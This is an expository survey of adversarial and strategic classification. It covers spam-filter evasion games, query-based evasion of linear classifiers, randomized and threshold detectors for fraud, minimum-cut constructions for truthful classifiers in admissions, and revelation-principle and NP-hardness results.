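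| Collection | Ordinary, unchanged mail | Equilibrium, unchanged mail | Ordinary, changed mail | Equilibrium, changed mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email provider | 0.957 | 0.924 | 0.912 | 0.925 |
| Mailing lists | 0.987 | 0.984 | 0.958 | 0.976 |
| Private mail | 0.961 | 0.944 | 0.903 | 0.912 |
| TREC 2007 | 0.980 | 0.979 | 0.955 | 0.961 |

On the email provider's mail, the equilibrium filter loses 0.033 if nobody adapts and gains only 0.013 if the adversary plays as predicted. Real mail from later periods is better evidence because its senders did not follow a model. On that mail, the equilibrium filter was significantly better than ordinary logistic regression in 59 comparisons and significantly worse in 5. It had little advantage on the TREC collection, which covers only a few months, and its advantage shrank as the training set grew. Training also took up to 150 times as long.

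### What the adversary knows

A spammer who cannot see a filter's weights can still send test messages to an account that the filter protects. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) study an attacker who has one rejected and one accepted message and can obtain the filter's decision on any other. The attacker wants an accepted message as close as possible to an ideal one, and must find it with a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

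Against a linear classifier with continuous features, the attacker starts with a rejected item and an accepted one, and changes the first into the second one feature at a time until the decision flips. The last feature changed must affect the decision. Starting close to the boundary, the attacker then varies each of the other features to see how far it must move to flip the decision again, which gives its relative weight. The lowest-cost evasion changes only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost. With this method, the attacker can get as close to the lowest possible cost as they like.

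A word is either present or absent, so the attacker cannot measure its weight by varying it gradually. Even deciding whether a given word could ever affect the filter's decision is NP-complete. But the attacker can reduce the number of changes without knowing the weights, by starting from an accepted message and repeatedly undoing a change, or replacing two changes with one, as long as the filter still accepts the result. Suppose a disguise has to lower the spam score by 10 and currently uses four words that each lower it by 3. A word worth 6 can replace two of them, and a word worth 5 can then replace the other two, so two words now lower the score by 11.

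If all changes are equally undesirable to the attacker, this search ends with at most twice the minimum number of changes. If a disguise with fewer than half as many changes existed, its most useful change would be worth more than the two least useful changes in the current disguise, so the attacker could still make a swap.

Lowd and Meek tried the attack on two filters trained on Hotmail messages. The table gives medians over the runs in which the attack got started.

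| Filter | Words available to the attacker | Queries | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 common words | 25,000 | 34 |
| Naive Bayes | 23,000 dictionary words | 261,000 | 23 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 common words | 10,000 | 12 |
| Maximum entropy | 23,000 dictionary words | 119,000 | 10 |

Even the worst disguise used only 50% more changes than necessary. The attack could not start in 16% of runs against naive Bayes and 28% against maximum entropy, because no exchange of words in the message bodies changed the classifier's decision. A provider that limits test messages would slow such an attacker, although better guesses about useful words would greatly reduce the number of test messages needed.

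The attacker may not even need carefully designed queries. In *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, Vorobeychik and Li (2014) prove that if a learner can efficiently find a good classifier within some class, an attacker can efficiently copy it from its decisions on ordinary items. The attacker's task is easier because the learner's classifier fits the attacker's data perfectly, while no classifier in the class may fit the learner's data perfectly. But the theorem guarantees a low error only on items like those the attacker has observed, and a disguised message may look quite different.

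Randomising between classifiers makes them harder for an attacker to copy. If two classifiers disagree on a share Δ of items and the learner uses one of them with probability p, the best copy has an error of Δ·min(p, 1 − p). For example, if two filters have errors of 4% and 6% and disagree on 8% of messages, an even mixture gives the attacker's copy an error of 4% and raises the filter's own error from 4% to 5%. Both errors change linearly between using only the better filter and mixing evenly, so a learner who weighs one error against the other can always do best at one of these two extremes. In Vorobeychik and Li's experiments, randomisation helped less when the learner had more training data, probably because the two classifiers then became more alike.

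These results weaken the case for keeping a classifier secret, but they don't show that publishing it is better. For any fixed spam filter, a spammer with mistaken beliefs gets no more spam through than one who knows the filter, so secrecy can't make that filter easier to evade and may make it harder.

College admissions are different, because applicants who deserve a place also respond to what they believe about the rule. Suppose deserving applicants have description g, undeserving ones have description b, and both can present x′. If the college announces that it accepts only g, the deserving applicants present g and the others gain nothing by presenting x′, so the college makes no errors. If it keeps the rule secret, and applicants remember that it used to accept only x′, both groups may present x′ and the college then cannot tell them apart.

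Shao, Xie and Yang analyse this problem in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025). In their model, agents cannot see the current classifier, so they respond to a weighted average of past ones. The learner can then make several times as many mistakes as it would with a published classifier. The size of the increase depends on how long agents remember old classifiers, or on how many different descriptions agents can change into the same one.

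### What the adversary wants

A learner who does not know the adversary's aims can prepare for the worst case, as if the game were zero-sum, but this can be too cautious. Brückner and colleagues tested a filter trained to withstand the most harmful removal of up to 25 words from each spam message. On later mail, their equilibrium version of logistic regression beat this filter in 57 comparisons and lost in 5.

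In Dritsoula and colleagues' game, an attack earns a reward even if the learner detects it, but the attacker loses a fixed amount when detected. This fits a malicious app that makes money from advertisements until the app store removes it. The learner loses whatever the attacker gains, and also loses from false alarms. Because false alarms depend only on the learner's classifier, committing first brings no advantage, as in the second version of the lending game.

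Suppose apps can show advertisements at three levels, which earn 1, 2 or 3. Of the honest apps, 50% use level 1, 30% level 2 and 20% level 3. One app in five is malicious, and its maker loses 4 if it is detected. A false alarm costs the store 3. If the store always removed level-3 apps, attackers would move to level 2, and the store would remove only honest apps. If it never removed any apps, all attackers would choose level 3, and the store would gain by removing the apps at that level.

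In equilibrium, the store removes level-3 apps with probability 1/4. Attackers then earn 2 on average at either level 2 or level 3, and 60% of them choose level 3. Out of every 100 apps, 12 malicious and 16 honest ones are at level 3. The store would gain 48 by removing the malicious ones and lose 48 by removing the honest ones, so it has no reason to change its rule.

The general proof follows the same reasoning. Both players' payoffs depend only on the probability that the learner detects each attack. Attackers use several attacks only if these have the same expected payoff, so attacks with higher rewards must be detected with higher probability. The difference in probability between two attacks must equal the difference in their rewards divided by the attacker's penalty for being detected. A randomly chosen threshold on the reward can produce any such pattern of probabilities, so the learner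 does no worse by using only threshold classifiers.

Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, drop the assumption that attackers keep their reward after detection, which is unrealistic for crimes such as bank fraud. They also allow several types of attacker with different aims, and the learner does not know which type is behind an attack. If attack v earns U(v) when it succeeds and costs the attacker L(v) when it fails, detection with probability π gives an average gain of (1 − π)U(v) − πL(v). To keep this gain at or below a limit G, the learner needs

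π ≥ (U(v) − G) / (U(v) + L(v)).

The learner sets one limit for each type and gives every item the highest detection probability that any of the limits requires, or zero if none requires detection. To apply these probabilities, the learner draws a random threshold between 0 and 1 and rejects every item whose probability is at least that high. The learner therefore has to choose only one number per type, rather than compare all possible classifiers.

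Roussillon and Loiseau illustrate this with 284,807 card payments, of which 0.172% were fraudulent. They replaced the recorded frauds with a simulated fraudster who chooses an amount A and gains all of it if the payment goes through and nothing otherwise. The formula becomes π = 1 − G/A, where π is the probability that the bank flags the payment and G is the limit on the fraudster's average gain. When a false alarm costs the bank 0.6% of the payment, G is about €70, and the bank should flag a €700 payment about 90% of the time. When a false alarm costs 7.4%, G rises to about €630, and the bank should flag only about 10% of such payments.

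The difference comes from how much the bank saves on legitimate payments. Raising the limit by €1 costs the bank €1 for each fraud, but saves it 0.6 cents in the first case, and 7.4 cents in the second, on each legitimate payment above the limit. The total cost and saving balance when about 29% of legitimate payments exceed the limit in the first case, and about 2.3% in the second. The bank can find the best limits from a large labelled sample without knowing the full distribution of payments, but it must also know what each type of attacker gains and loses.

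Researchers in adversarial risk analysis, a branch of decision analysis, object to the assumption that the players know this much about each other, because adversaries hide their aims and may not share the learner's estimates. In the lending game, suppose that half of the dishonest applicants lose only 1 when the lender catches them. A lender who believes that all of them lose 4, and therefore verifies 51% of applications, does not deter this half. The lender's average loss rises from 0.51 to 1.98. Verifying 81% would deter all the dishonest applicants, with an average loss of 0.81.

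Adversarial risk analysis advises only one player, the learner. The learner assigns probabilities to the adversary's possible payoffs and beliefs, then simulates the adversary's best choice for many random draws from them to forecast attacks. It picks the classifier with the best expected result against this forecast. The probabilities are hard to justify, especially when the adversary's choice depends on what the adversary believes about the learner.

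### Training against the adversary's replies

Li and Vorobeychik study a game with yes-or-no features in which the learner moves first and the spammers have budgets. They treat each spam message in the training set as its sender's ideal message. If the filter rejects it, the sender switches to the accepted message that costs least to reach, or keeps the original if that cost exceeds the budget. The learner's optimisation problem is bilevel, meaning that it contains another optimisation problem, here one for each sender.

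Li and Vorobeychik turn this into an integer program. For every sender and every possible disguise, a variable equals 1 if the sender uses that disguise, and constraints ensure that the disguise used is the sender's best choice under the filter's weights. Listing all disguises is impossible, so they start with a few, find the best weights, compute each sender's best reply, add any new disguises and solve again. They also group the spam into 100 clusters to reduce the number of senders. The resulting filter clearly outperformed a standard one and an earlier leader–follower method by Brückner and Scheffer, but the program can handle only dozens of features.

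Their second method handles thousands. It trains an ordinary classifier, computes the senders' best replies, adds these to the training data as spam and trains again until no new replies appear. This took between 5 and 20 rounds and worked nearly as well as the integer program. Retraining keeps every earlier disguise in the data, unlike the 2004 simulation, where the filter kept losing the ability to catch old ones. The process must eventually stop if the number of possible messages is finite.

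Once retraining stops, the training data contain every sender's best reply to the final filter. The training loss is therefore an upper bound on the loss these replies would cause, and retraining minimises that bound. The bound may be far too high. If a sender has used three disguises during retraining, the training loss includes all three and the original message, although only one of the four will arrive. The guarantee also requires exact best replies, which are NP-hard to compute in many models. Li and Vorobeychik instead search step by step from several random starting points, which gives a weaker, probabilistic guarantee.

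Unlike the text-message filters of Salman and colleagues, the retrained filters also performed well in experiments where the adversary behaved differently from the one modeled in training.

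## The best classifier as a minimum cut

Li and Vorobeychik's retraining method produces a good filter, but not necessarily the best one. Krishnaswamy and colleagues studied a game in which a fast algorithm finds the best classifier. Every agent wants to be accepted and can change its description only by withholding parts of it. The algorithm computes a minimum cut, and a similar cut solves a simple version of the spam game.

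### From applications to a network

Withholding is a problem only if some people really have nothing to report. If every past applicant to a college had taken both the SAT and the ACT, the college could reject all incomplete applications, and nobody would leave out a score. But some applicants take only one test. Krishnaswamy and colleagues mention similar cases, such as law schools that accept either of two entrance tests, and universities that let students switch a course to pass/fail after they know how they did.

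The college has to decide which descriptions to accept. Krishnaswamy and colleagues represent this decision as a cut in a network with a source s, a sink t and one node for each description x. As before, D⁻(x) and D⁺(x) are the shares of undeserving and deserving agents with description x. The network has these edges:

- from s to each x, with capacity D⁻(x)
- from each x to t, with capacity D⁺(x)
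- from x to x′, with infinite capacity, whenever an agent with description x can present x′

The MINCUT classifier rejects the descriptions on the source side of a minimum cut and accepts those on the sink side. If x is on the sink side, the cut includes the edge from s to x, whose capacity D⁻(x) is the error from accepting x. If x is on the source side, the cut includes the edge from x to t, whose capacity D⁺(x) is the error from rejecting x.

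### Why the minimum cut is the best classifier

A classifier is truthful if no agent gains by presenting itself as something else. In the graph, this means that if an arrow leads from x to x′ and the classifier accepts x′, it must also accept x. The proof shows that the cuts with finite capacity are exactly the truthful classifiers.

A cut with finite capacity contains no infinite edge, so its classifier never rejects x while accepting an x′ that x can become. The classifier is therefore truthful. Conversely, every truthful classifier gives a cut with finite capacity. The descriptions it rejects go on the source side and those it accepts go on the sink side, and no infinite edge leads from the source side to the sink side.

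The capacity of a finite cut is

Σ D⁻(x) over accepted x + Σ D⁺(x) over rejected x.

Under a truthful classifier, agents have no reason to withhold anything, so this sum is also the classification error after they respond. The minimum cut therefore gives the truthful classifier with the lowest error. Because withholding is transitive, the revelation principle holds: every classifier has a truthful counterpart that accepts the same agents. No classifier can therefore have a lower error than the one the minimum cut gives.

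Under a truthful classifier, an applicant gets the best result available to them by reporting everything, so they don't need to know the rule to respond well to it.

The calculation takes time polynomial in the number of descriptions, although there are far more classifiers than descriptions. Suppose a form has ten yes-or-no questions and applicants may leave any of them blank. There are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible forms, and 2 to the power of 59,049 classifiers. The graph has about 9.7 million arrows between different forms, but the network needs only the 393,660 arrows that blank out a single answer. If a finite cut rejects a form, it must also reject the same form with one answer missing, then with two missing, and so on, so the arrows that blank out several answers at once are redundant. The number of forms still triples with every additional question.

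### A college with four kinds of applicants

The following invented example has four descriptions, each giving the SAT result first and the ACT result second. Applicants with one low score can hide it, so arrows lead from "low, high" to "missing, high" and from "high, low" to "high, missing". The college rejects any description not in the table and loses nothing by doing so, because no applicant truly has one.

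| Description | Deserving | Undeserving | Naive rule | Minimum cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low, high | 0.02 | 0.28 | reject | reject |
| missing, high | 0.20 | 0.05 | accept | reject |
| high, missing | 0.30 | 0.05 | accept | accept |
| high, low | 0.08 | 0.02 | accept | accept |

A college that ignores withholding accepts a description whenever more deserving than undeserving applicants have it. It expects an error of 0.02 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.14. But the "low, high" applicants hide their SAT scores and get in. In that group, the college now wrongly accepts 0.28 of all applicants instead of wrongly rejecting 0.02, so its total error rises to 0.40.

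A truthful rule can't accept "missing, high" and reject "low, high". Rejecting both adds 0.02 + 0.20 = 0.22 to the error, accepting both adds 0.28 + 0.05 = 0.33, and accepting only "low, high" adds 0.48. For applicants with high SAT scores, accepting both descriptions adds 0.07, and every other truthful choice adds at least 0.32. The minimum cut therefore rejects the descriptions in the top two rows and accepts the others, with a total error of 0.29.

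The result depends on the direction of the infinite edges. The main text of the published paper by Krishnaswamy and colleagues has them the right way round, but the proof in its supplement and an earlier workshop version have them running from x′ to x. With the reversed edges, the minimum cut in this example has a capacity of 0.14 and returns the naive rule, whose real error is 0.40. The reversed direction is correct in a companion paper, *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer, 2021), because accepted agents are on the source side of its network.

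A flow of 0.29 confirms that no other cut is smaller:

| Route | Flow |
|---|---|
| s → (low, high) → t | 0.02 |
| s → (low, high) → (missing, high) → t | 0.15 |
| s → (missing, high) → t | 0.05 |
| s → (high, missing) → t | 0.05 |
| s → (high, low) → t | 0.02 |

Each route pairs undeserving applicants with an equal number of deserving ones whose description they can present. The route that carries 0.15, for example, pairs undeserving "low, high" applicants with deserving applicants who took only the ACT. The college can't judge both applicants in a pair correctly, because withholding is transitive, so the undeserving applicant can present whatever gets the deserving one accepted. The flow therefore proves that every classifier, truthful or not, has an error of at least 0.29.

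The best rule can treat honest applicants harshly. In this example, the college rejects everyone who took only the ACT and did well, even though 80% of them deserve a place. Krishnaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may hurt people with more missing data, such as immigrants without a credit history. They consider this partly unavoidable, since a college that accepted an empty application would have to accept everyone.

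In Krishnaswamy and colleagues' own example, the best rule also treats two similar groups differently. Each applicant's SAT and ACT results can be high, low or missing, and the eight possible descriptions are equally common. Of the applicants with one high score and no other score, 60% deserve a place, whichever test they took. Of those with one high and one low score, 70% deserve a place if the high score is on the SAT, but only 30% if it is on the ACT. If nobody withheld scores, the best rule would accept a single high score on either test and have an error of 25%. Withholding raises that rule's error to 30%. The minimum cut lowers it to 27.5% by rejecting applicants who report only a high ACT score, while still accepting those who report only a high SAT score. Applicants who took only one test and scored high are equally deserving in both groups, but those who join the ACT-only group by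 withholding a low SAT score are weaker than those who join the SAT-only group by withholding a low ACT score.

### Flow as a measure of imitation

*Distinguishing Distributions When Samples Are Strategically Transformed* (Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer, 2019) had already used almost the same network for a different problem. In that problem, an agent is either good or bad and submits many items, such as a musician's recordings. Good and bad agents produce different kinds of items at different rates, and both can alter an item before submitting it. The edges from the source carry the bad agent's rates, the edges to the sink carry the good agent's rates, and the infinite edges represent the possible alterations.

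Suppose a band asks applicants for recordings. Musicians can crop a long recording, but can't lengthen a short one. A good musician produces 60% long recordings and 40% short ones, and a bad musician produces 20% long and 80% short. The maximum flow, which is the largest share of the good musician's output that the bad one can imitate, is 0.6, with 0.2 passing through the long recordings and 0.4 through the short ones. The minimum cut separates long recordings from short ones, and the remaining 0.4 equals the difference between the two musicians' shares of long recordings.

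The band can therefore accept anyone for whom at least 40% of the submitted recordings are long, a threshold halfway between the two rates. If the rates differ by ε, then 2 ln(1/δ)/ε² items are enough to keep the probability of each kind of error at or below δ. Here, 38 recordings are enough to keep each probability at or below 5%. For alterations like cropping, which are transitive and can't be undone, Zhang and colleagues show that the good musician does best by submitting every recording unaltered.

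### The spam game with free changes

In spam filtering, only spammers change their messages. Suppose each change is either free or impossible, and the spammer wants to get as much spam delivered as possible. A minimum cut solves this game too. The solution below is derived here rather than taken from a paper.

The network contains each description twice, once as a spam message before any change and once as a message that arrives at the filter. It has these edges:

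- from s to each spam message x, with capacity equal to the mass of x in spam
- from x to every x′ that the spammer can present, including x itself, with infinite capacity
- from each arriving message x′ to t, with capacity equal to the mass of x′ in legitimate mail

The filter accepts the arriving messages on the sink side. If the spammer can turn x into an accepted message, the infinite edge forces x onto the sink side as well, which adds that spam to the cut's capacity. Otherwise x can stay on the source side and add nothing. For a given filter, the smallest possible capacity is therefore the legitimate mail that the filter rejects plus the spam that can get through. This sum is the filter's error against the best possible spammer, so the minimum cut gives the filter with the lowest such error.

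The maximum flow gives the spammer's strategy. The flow from x to x′ is the amount of spam x that the spammer sends as x′. The spammer can send any leftover spam x as any message that x can reach. The flow into each x′ is no larger than either the spam or the legitimate mail that arrives there. A filter that accepts x′ therefore lets in at least that much spam, and a filter that rejects x′ blocks at least that much legitimate mail. Every filter's error is therefore at least the total flow.

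The filter from the minimum cut guarantees an error no higher than the capacity of the cut, and the spammer's strategy guarantees an error no lower than the flow, which equals that capacity. The spammer can't change how much legitimate mail a filter rejects, so getting the most spam through also causes the most errors. The filter and the spammer's strategy therefore form a Nash equilibrium.

The learner doesn't have to randomise in this equilibrium, but the spammer may have to. In the earlier example, where the spammer can turn M into x₁ or x₂, the maximum flow sends 0.25 through each disguise. A filter that accepts both x₁ and x₂ is a best response if the spammer uses each disguise half the time.

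#### The three-word example again

Unequal penalties only change the capacities. With the 10-point penalty used by Dalvi and colleagues, delivering a spam message lowers the filter's score by 2 points, from 1 to −1, and rejecting a legitimate one lowers it by 11, from 1 to −10. The capacities for spam therefore get a factor of 2, and those for legitimate messages get a factor of 11.

In the example with the words "pills", "meeting" and "agenda", suppose that spammers can add any of these words without penalty but can't remove any. The classifier given by the minimum cut rejects every message that contains "pills". It blocks 10% of legitimate mail and misses the 20% of spam that doesn't contain the word, for an average score of 0.25 points per message. The adversary-aware filter of 2004 scores 0.53 if spammers use the disguise it was designed to counter. If they leave out "meeting", it misses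 92% of the spam and its score drops to −0.20.

At this penalty, rejecting a message is worthwhile only if its share of spam is at least 5.5 times its share of legitimate mail. The last column of the table shows one way spammers can reach that ratio for all four messages with "pills".

| Message | Share of legitimate mail | Share of spam that justifies rejection | Share of spam without changes | Share of spam in equilibrium |
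|---|---|---|---|---|
| pills | 4% | 22% | 64.8% | 45.3% |
| pills, agenda | 1% | 5.5% | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| pills, meeting | 4% | 22% | 7.2% | 22.0% |
| pills, meeting, agenda | 1% | 5.5% | 0.8% | 5.5% |

If spammers left all their messages unchanged, the filter would do better to accept the two messages that contain both "pills" and "meeting". Spammers would then add "meeting" to everything. In equilibrium, they add it just often enough that the filter gains nothing by accepting those two messages.

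This works only because changes cost nothing. The filter rejects all four messages, so if a disguise had even a small cost, the spammer would leave the message unchanged and the equilibrium would break down. The derivation therefore doesn't prove the equilibrium theorem of Dalvi and colleagues, in which each change costs 1. The filter's guarantee still holds, since costs can only discourage spammers from using disguises that were already available.

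*Probabilistic Couplings for Probabilistic Reasoning* (2017) uses the max-flow min-cut theorem to match two probability distributions in a similar way. Applied to spam, the condition for a match is that, for every set S of spam messages,

spam(S) ≤ k · legitimate(R(S)) + δ,

where R(S) contains everything that the messages in S can become, k is the ratio of the two penalties, and δ is the share of spam that the spammer can't match with legitimate mail. In the three-word example, k is 5.5. The messages with "pills" make up 80% of spam, and they can become only messages that account for 10% of legitimate mail. The smallest possible δ is therefore 80% − 55% = 25%.

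#### Why the graph can have any shape

The spam network works for any manipulation graph, transitive or not. In the earlier example with a twenty-word limit, a spammer can turn a message M into M₁, and M₁ into M₂, but can't turn M directly into M₂. If all spam starts as M and all legitimate mail is M₂, a filter that accepts only M₂ makes no errors. The MINCUT network would miss this filter because flow could travel from M through M₁ to M₂, a change no spammer can make. The spam network avoids this problem because each of its routes contains only one change.

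College admissions can't avoid the issue this way, because deserving applicants also change what they present. If they always presented their true descriptions, the two-copy network would work there too. When the graph is transitive, both networks give the same minimum error. Suppose a spam filter accepts x′ but rejects some x that can become x′. Accepting x too lets through more legitimate mail but no more spam, because, by transitivity, any spam that can become x can also become x′.

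### Other uses of cuts in classification

The same type of cut solves a problem without an adversary. Tao (2025), in *Monotone Classification with Relative Approximations*, considers software that decides whether an Amazon advertisement and an eBay advertisement are for the same product. Each pair of advertisements has several similarity scores, for instance for the name and the price. If a monotone classifier accepts one pair, it also accepts every pair whose scores are all at least as high. If an arrow leads from each pair to every pair whose scores are all equal or lower, the monotone classifiers are exactly the truthful ones, and a minimum cut finds the best of them.

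Finding the best classifier this way requires knowing the correct answer for each pair, which people may have to check by hand. Tao proves that finding the best monotone classifier for n pairs with probability above 2/3 requires checking a number of pairs proportional to n, even if there is only one feature. Finding a monotone classifier whose error is at most 1 + ε times that of the best takes only about w/ε² checks, ignoring logarithmic factors, where w is the size of the largest set of pairs in which none equals or beats another on every feature.

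Other researchers use minimum cuts to label linked items. Torkamani (2013), in *Convex Adversarial Collective Classification*, studies web spam, where linked pages often belong to the same class. Each page is a node, and each link is an edge with a finite capacity in both directions. The capacity is the penalty for putting the two linked pages in different classes.

Suppose page A has a penalty of 1 if labelled spam and 3 if labelled legitimate, and page B has a penalty of 2 if labelled spam and 1 if labelled legitimate. Without a link, labelling A as spam and B as legitimate gives the lowest total penalty, 2. If a link adds a penalty of 2 for different labels, that total rises to 4, and labelling both pages as spam gives only 3. The link is an edge between two different pages, whereas an infinite edge in a MINCUT network joins two descriptions that the same agent could present.

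The adversary in Torkamani's model can change up to a fixed number of yes-or-no features across all the pages. The cut labels the pages once the classifier's weights are fixed, but it doesn't determine the weights. Torkamani finds the weights that best withstand the worst possible changes by solving a convex quadratic program, an optimisation problem solvable in polynomial time.

*ARC* (Behpour, Xing and Ziebart, 2018) instead uses a minimum cut to compute the adversary's move. Its system attaches labels such as "sky" and "clouds" to images, and related labels tend to occur together. The adversary doesn't change the image. It chooses which labels count as correct, trying to make the predictor's answers as wrong as possible while keeping certain statistics in line with the training data. The adversary represents uncertainty about the true labels when training data are limited, not a person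 who gains from mistakes. The algorithm repeatedly solves the game for a short list of possible labellings and adds each player's best response to the list. It finds the adversary's best response with a minimum cut, and the predictor's by choosing each label separately.

### What the 2021 theorem assumes

The optimality of MINCUT depends on these conditions:

1. There are finitely many descriptions, and the learner knows how many deserving and undeserving agents have each one.
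2. Each change is either free or impossible.
3. The manipulation graph is transitive.
4. Every agent wants to be accepted.
5. There are only two outcomes.
6. The learner may use any classifier, however complicated.

In practice, the learner has only a sample of past cases. Krishnaswamy and colleagues build the network from the descriptions in the sample and use their observed frequencies as capacities. A sample of m cases gives at most m description nodes, so the calculation stays manageable even if the number of possible descriptions is enormous. But the theorem then guarantees the lowest error only on the sample.

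If changes have costs, an agent may be able to reach an accepted description but decide that it isn't worth the cost, and an infinite edge can't represent that decision. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) relates a version of the problem that allows more general costs to maximum cuts, which are much harder to find than minimum cuts. In that construction, a classifier that can't be improved by changing a single decision corresponds to a cut that can't be improved by moving a single node. No fast algorithm is known for finding even such a locally best cut in a graph with arbitrary weights.

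Each infinite edge points the way it does because every applicant wants to be accepted. If some applicants preferred rejection, perhaps because they were applying only to please their parents, they might hide good scores to avoid being accepted. Zhang and colleagues prove that with three outcomes and agents who rank them differently, finding the best truthful rule that doesn't randomise is NP-hard, even if the graph is transitive.

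The proof also assumes that the errors for different descriptions add up. A college with a fixed number of places doesn't fit this assumption, because accepting one group leaves less room for another. Zhang and colleagues extend the method to some costs that depend on the whole set of decisions, such as a fixed overhead that the college pays if it accepts anyone. Their algorithm still runs in polynomial time if the cost is submodular. With two outcomes, this means that for any two sets of applicants, the cost of accepting one set plus the cost of accepting the other is at least the cost of accepting everyone in either set plus the cost of accepting only those in both.

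## When the cut is optimal and when the problem becomes hard

MINCUT finds the best truthful classifier. Whether an untruthful classifier can do better depends on the manipulation graph.

### The revelation principle

Economists asked this question long before computer scientists studied strategic classification. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that designs rules for people with private information. Under its revelation principle, a designer can replace any rule with a truthful one that gives everybody the same outcome. The usual version applies when people can claim anything, as bidders in an auction can name any price. Under partial verification, each person can make only some false claims. For example, a customer in an online marketplace may be able to pretend to have arrived later than they did, but not earlier.

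In *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design* (1986), Green and Laffont worked out when the revelation principle still holds under limits on what agents can report. Their condition, which economists call the nested range condition, amounts to transitivity in a manipulation graph.

The proof for transitive graphs replaces any rule f the learner uses with a new rule f*. Under f*, anyone who presents description x gets the best outcome that an agent whose true description is x could get under f by choosing which description to present.

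Under the new rule, an agent with description x gains nothing by presenting x′. Under the old rule, an agent with description x′ got f*(x′) by presenting some x″. By transitivity, the agent with description x could have presented x″ too, but it chose a presentation that gave it f*(x), so it likes f*(x) at least as much as f*(x′). The new rule is therefore truthful, and everyone gets the same outcome as before. The proof works for any number of outcomes, even if agents with different descriptions want different things.

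If the graph is not transitive, agents with some description x can present x′, and agents with x′ can present x″, but agents with x can't present x″. A learner who wants to accept agents with x′ and x″ but reject those with x can accept only reports of x″. Agents with x′ will then present x″, which agents with x can't do. A truthful rule would have to accept x′ itself, so agents with x would present x′ and be accepted too. Transitivity is therefore necessary as well as sufficient, as Zhang and colleagues note, citing earlier work by Andrew Kephart and Conitzer.

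*The Revelation Principle for Mechanism Design with Signaling Costs* (Kephart and Conitzer, 2021) extends conditions of this kind to false reports that carry a cost. Kephart's earlier thesis of the same title (2017) also considers a learner who has already decided whom to accept. A truthful rule may achieve those decisions even if the graph is not transitive. But checking whether the learner can safely ignore untruthful rules is coNP-complete, so nobody knows a fast method that always works.

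### A rule that relies on false appearances

In an example from Kephart, a buyer inspects crates of produce that are fresh, decent or rotten, and wants to accept all but the rotten ones. A sale is worth 20 to the seller. Making decent produce look fresh costs 10, and so does making rotten produce look decent, but making rotten produce look fresh costs 30. Sellers can therefore profit from improving a crate's appearance by one grade but not by two.

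If the buyer accepts crates that look fresh or decent, sellers of rotten produce make it look decent. If the buyer accepts only crates that look fresh, sellers of decent produce make it look fresh and sell it, while sellers of rotten produce give up. The buyer then makes no mistakes, although sellers of decent produce have to spend 10 on dyes or scents.

Suppose 40% of crates are rotten, 30% decent and 30% fresh. MINCUT would accept every crate, with an error of 0.40, because the only other sensible truthful rule is to reject every crate, with an error of 0.60. Its maximum flow pairs rotten crates with decent and fresh ones. If the graph were transitive, these pairs would prove that some error is unavoidable, because a rotten crate could imitate whatever got its partner accepted. That proof fails here because a decent crate can take on an appearance that a rotten one can't.

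Payments would make a truthful rule possible. If the buyer paid 10 to every seller who admitted that a crate was rotten, these sellers would earn as much by admitting it as by making the crate look decent. Sellers of better produce would still prefer the 20 they earn from a sale.

The buyer could also ask sellers what they have and then tell them what to show. For example, the buyer would tell a seller who admits to having decent produce to make it look fresh. *Score-based mechanisms* (2024) splits rules in this way, into a recommendation of which score an agent should produce and a decision based on that score. Such a rule is truthful in a formal sense, because agents report their true descriptions before they produce any evidence. But the learner still has to work out what each agent should show, which Kephart identifies as the hard part.

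The buyer's method works only because sellers of decent produce also change its appearance. If they never did, accepting only fresh-looking crates would reject all the decent ones, for an error of 0.30. Also accepting decent-looking crates would let in the rotten ones, for an error of 0.40. The method can't help a spam filter, because senders of legitimate mail never change their messages.

### Foresight

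Seven years before the MINCUT paper, the economics paper *Persuasion and dynamic communication* (Sher, 2014) reduced a similar problem to maximum flow under a condition called foresight. In that problem, a speaker presents evidence to persuade a listener to accept a request.

Foresight requires every deserving agent to have one piece of evidence that is hardest to copy. Any undeserving agent who can present it can also present everything else the deserving agent can. In a transitive graph, this evidence is the agent's true description. In the spam game, it is the legitimate message, because its sender has nothing else to present. The produce example also has foresight, because sellers of decent produce can show a fresh-looking crate, which sellers of rotten produce can't profitably copy.

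A minimum cut can solve all three cases as follows. Join each undeserving agent to every deserving agent whose hardest-to-copy evidence it can present. No rule can judge both members of such a pair correctly, because the undeserving one can present whatever gets the deserving one accepted. The learner therefore has to misjudge at least one member of every pair. The cheapest way to do so is a minimum cut in a network with three kinds of edges:

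- from s to each undeserving agent, with capacity equal to its share of the population
- from each undeserving agent to the deserving agents it is paired with, with infinite capacity
- from each deserving agent to t, with capacity equal to its share of the population

The learner then accepts the hardest-to-copy evidence of every deserving agent that the cut leaves on the sink side. Undeserving agents on the source side can't present any of it. In the produce example there are no pairs, so the minimum cut is zero, which matches the buyer's perfect rule.

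### Hardness without the revelation principle

Foresight fails when different undeserving agents can copy different pieces of a deserving agent's evidence. Suppose one deserving applicant can show certificate P₁ or P₂, and another can show Q₁ or Q₂. One undeserving applicant can show P₁ or Q₁, and another can show P₂ or Q₂. A college that accepts P₁ and Q₁ admits both deserving applicants and one undeserving one. If it accepts P₁ and Q₂, it admits all four. The best certificate to accept from one deserving applicant therefore depends on which certificate the college accepts from the other.

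With many applicants, these choices can be as hard as MinSAT, an NP-hard problem in logic. A MinSAT problem has variables that can be true or false, and clauses such as "p is true or q is false". The task is to choose values that satisfy as few clauses as possible. Zhang and colleagues turn each variable into a deserving agent with two certificates, one for "true" and one for "false". Each clause becomes an undeserving agent that can show the certificates for the values listed in the clause.

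Rejecting a deserving agent is worse than accepting all the undeserving ones, so the learner has to accept a certificate from each deserving agent. Accepting the agent's own description instead would not help, because every undeserving agent can copy it. The number of undeserving agents accepted then equals the number of satisfied clauses. Finding the best classifier is therefore NP-hard when the revelation principle does not hold, even if there are only two outcomes and everyone wants to be accepted.

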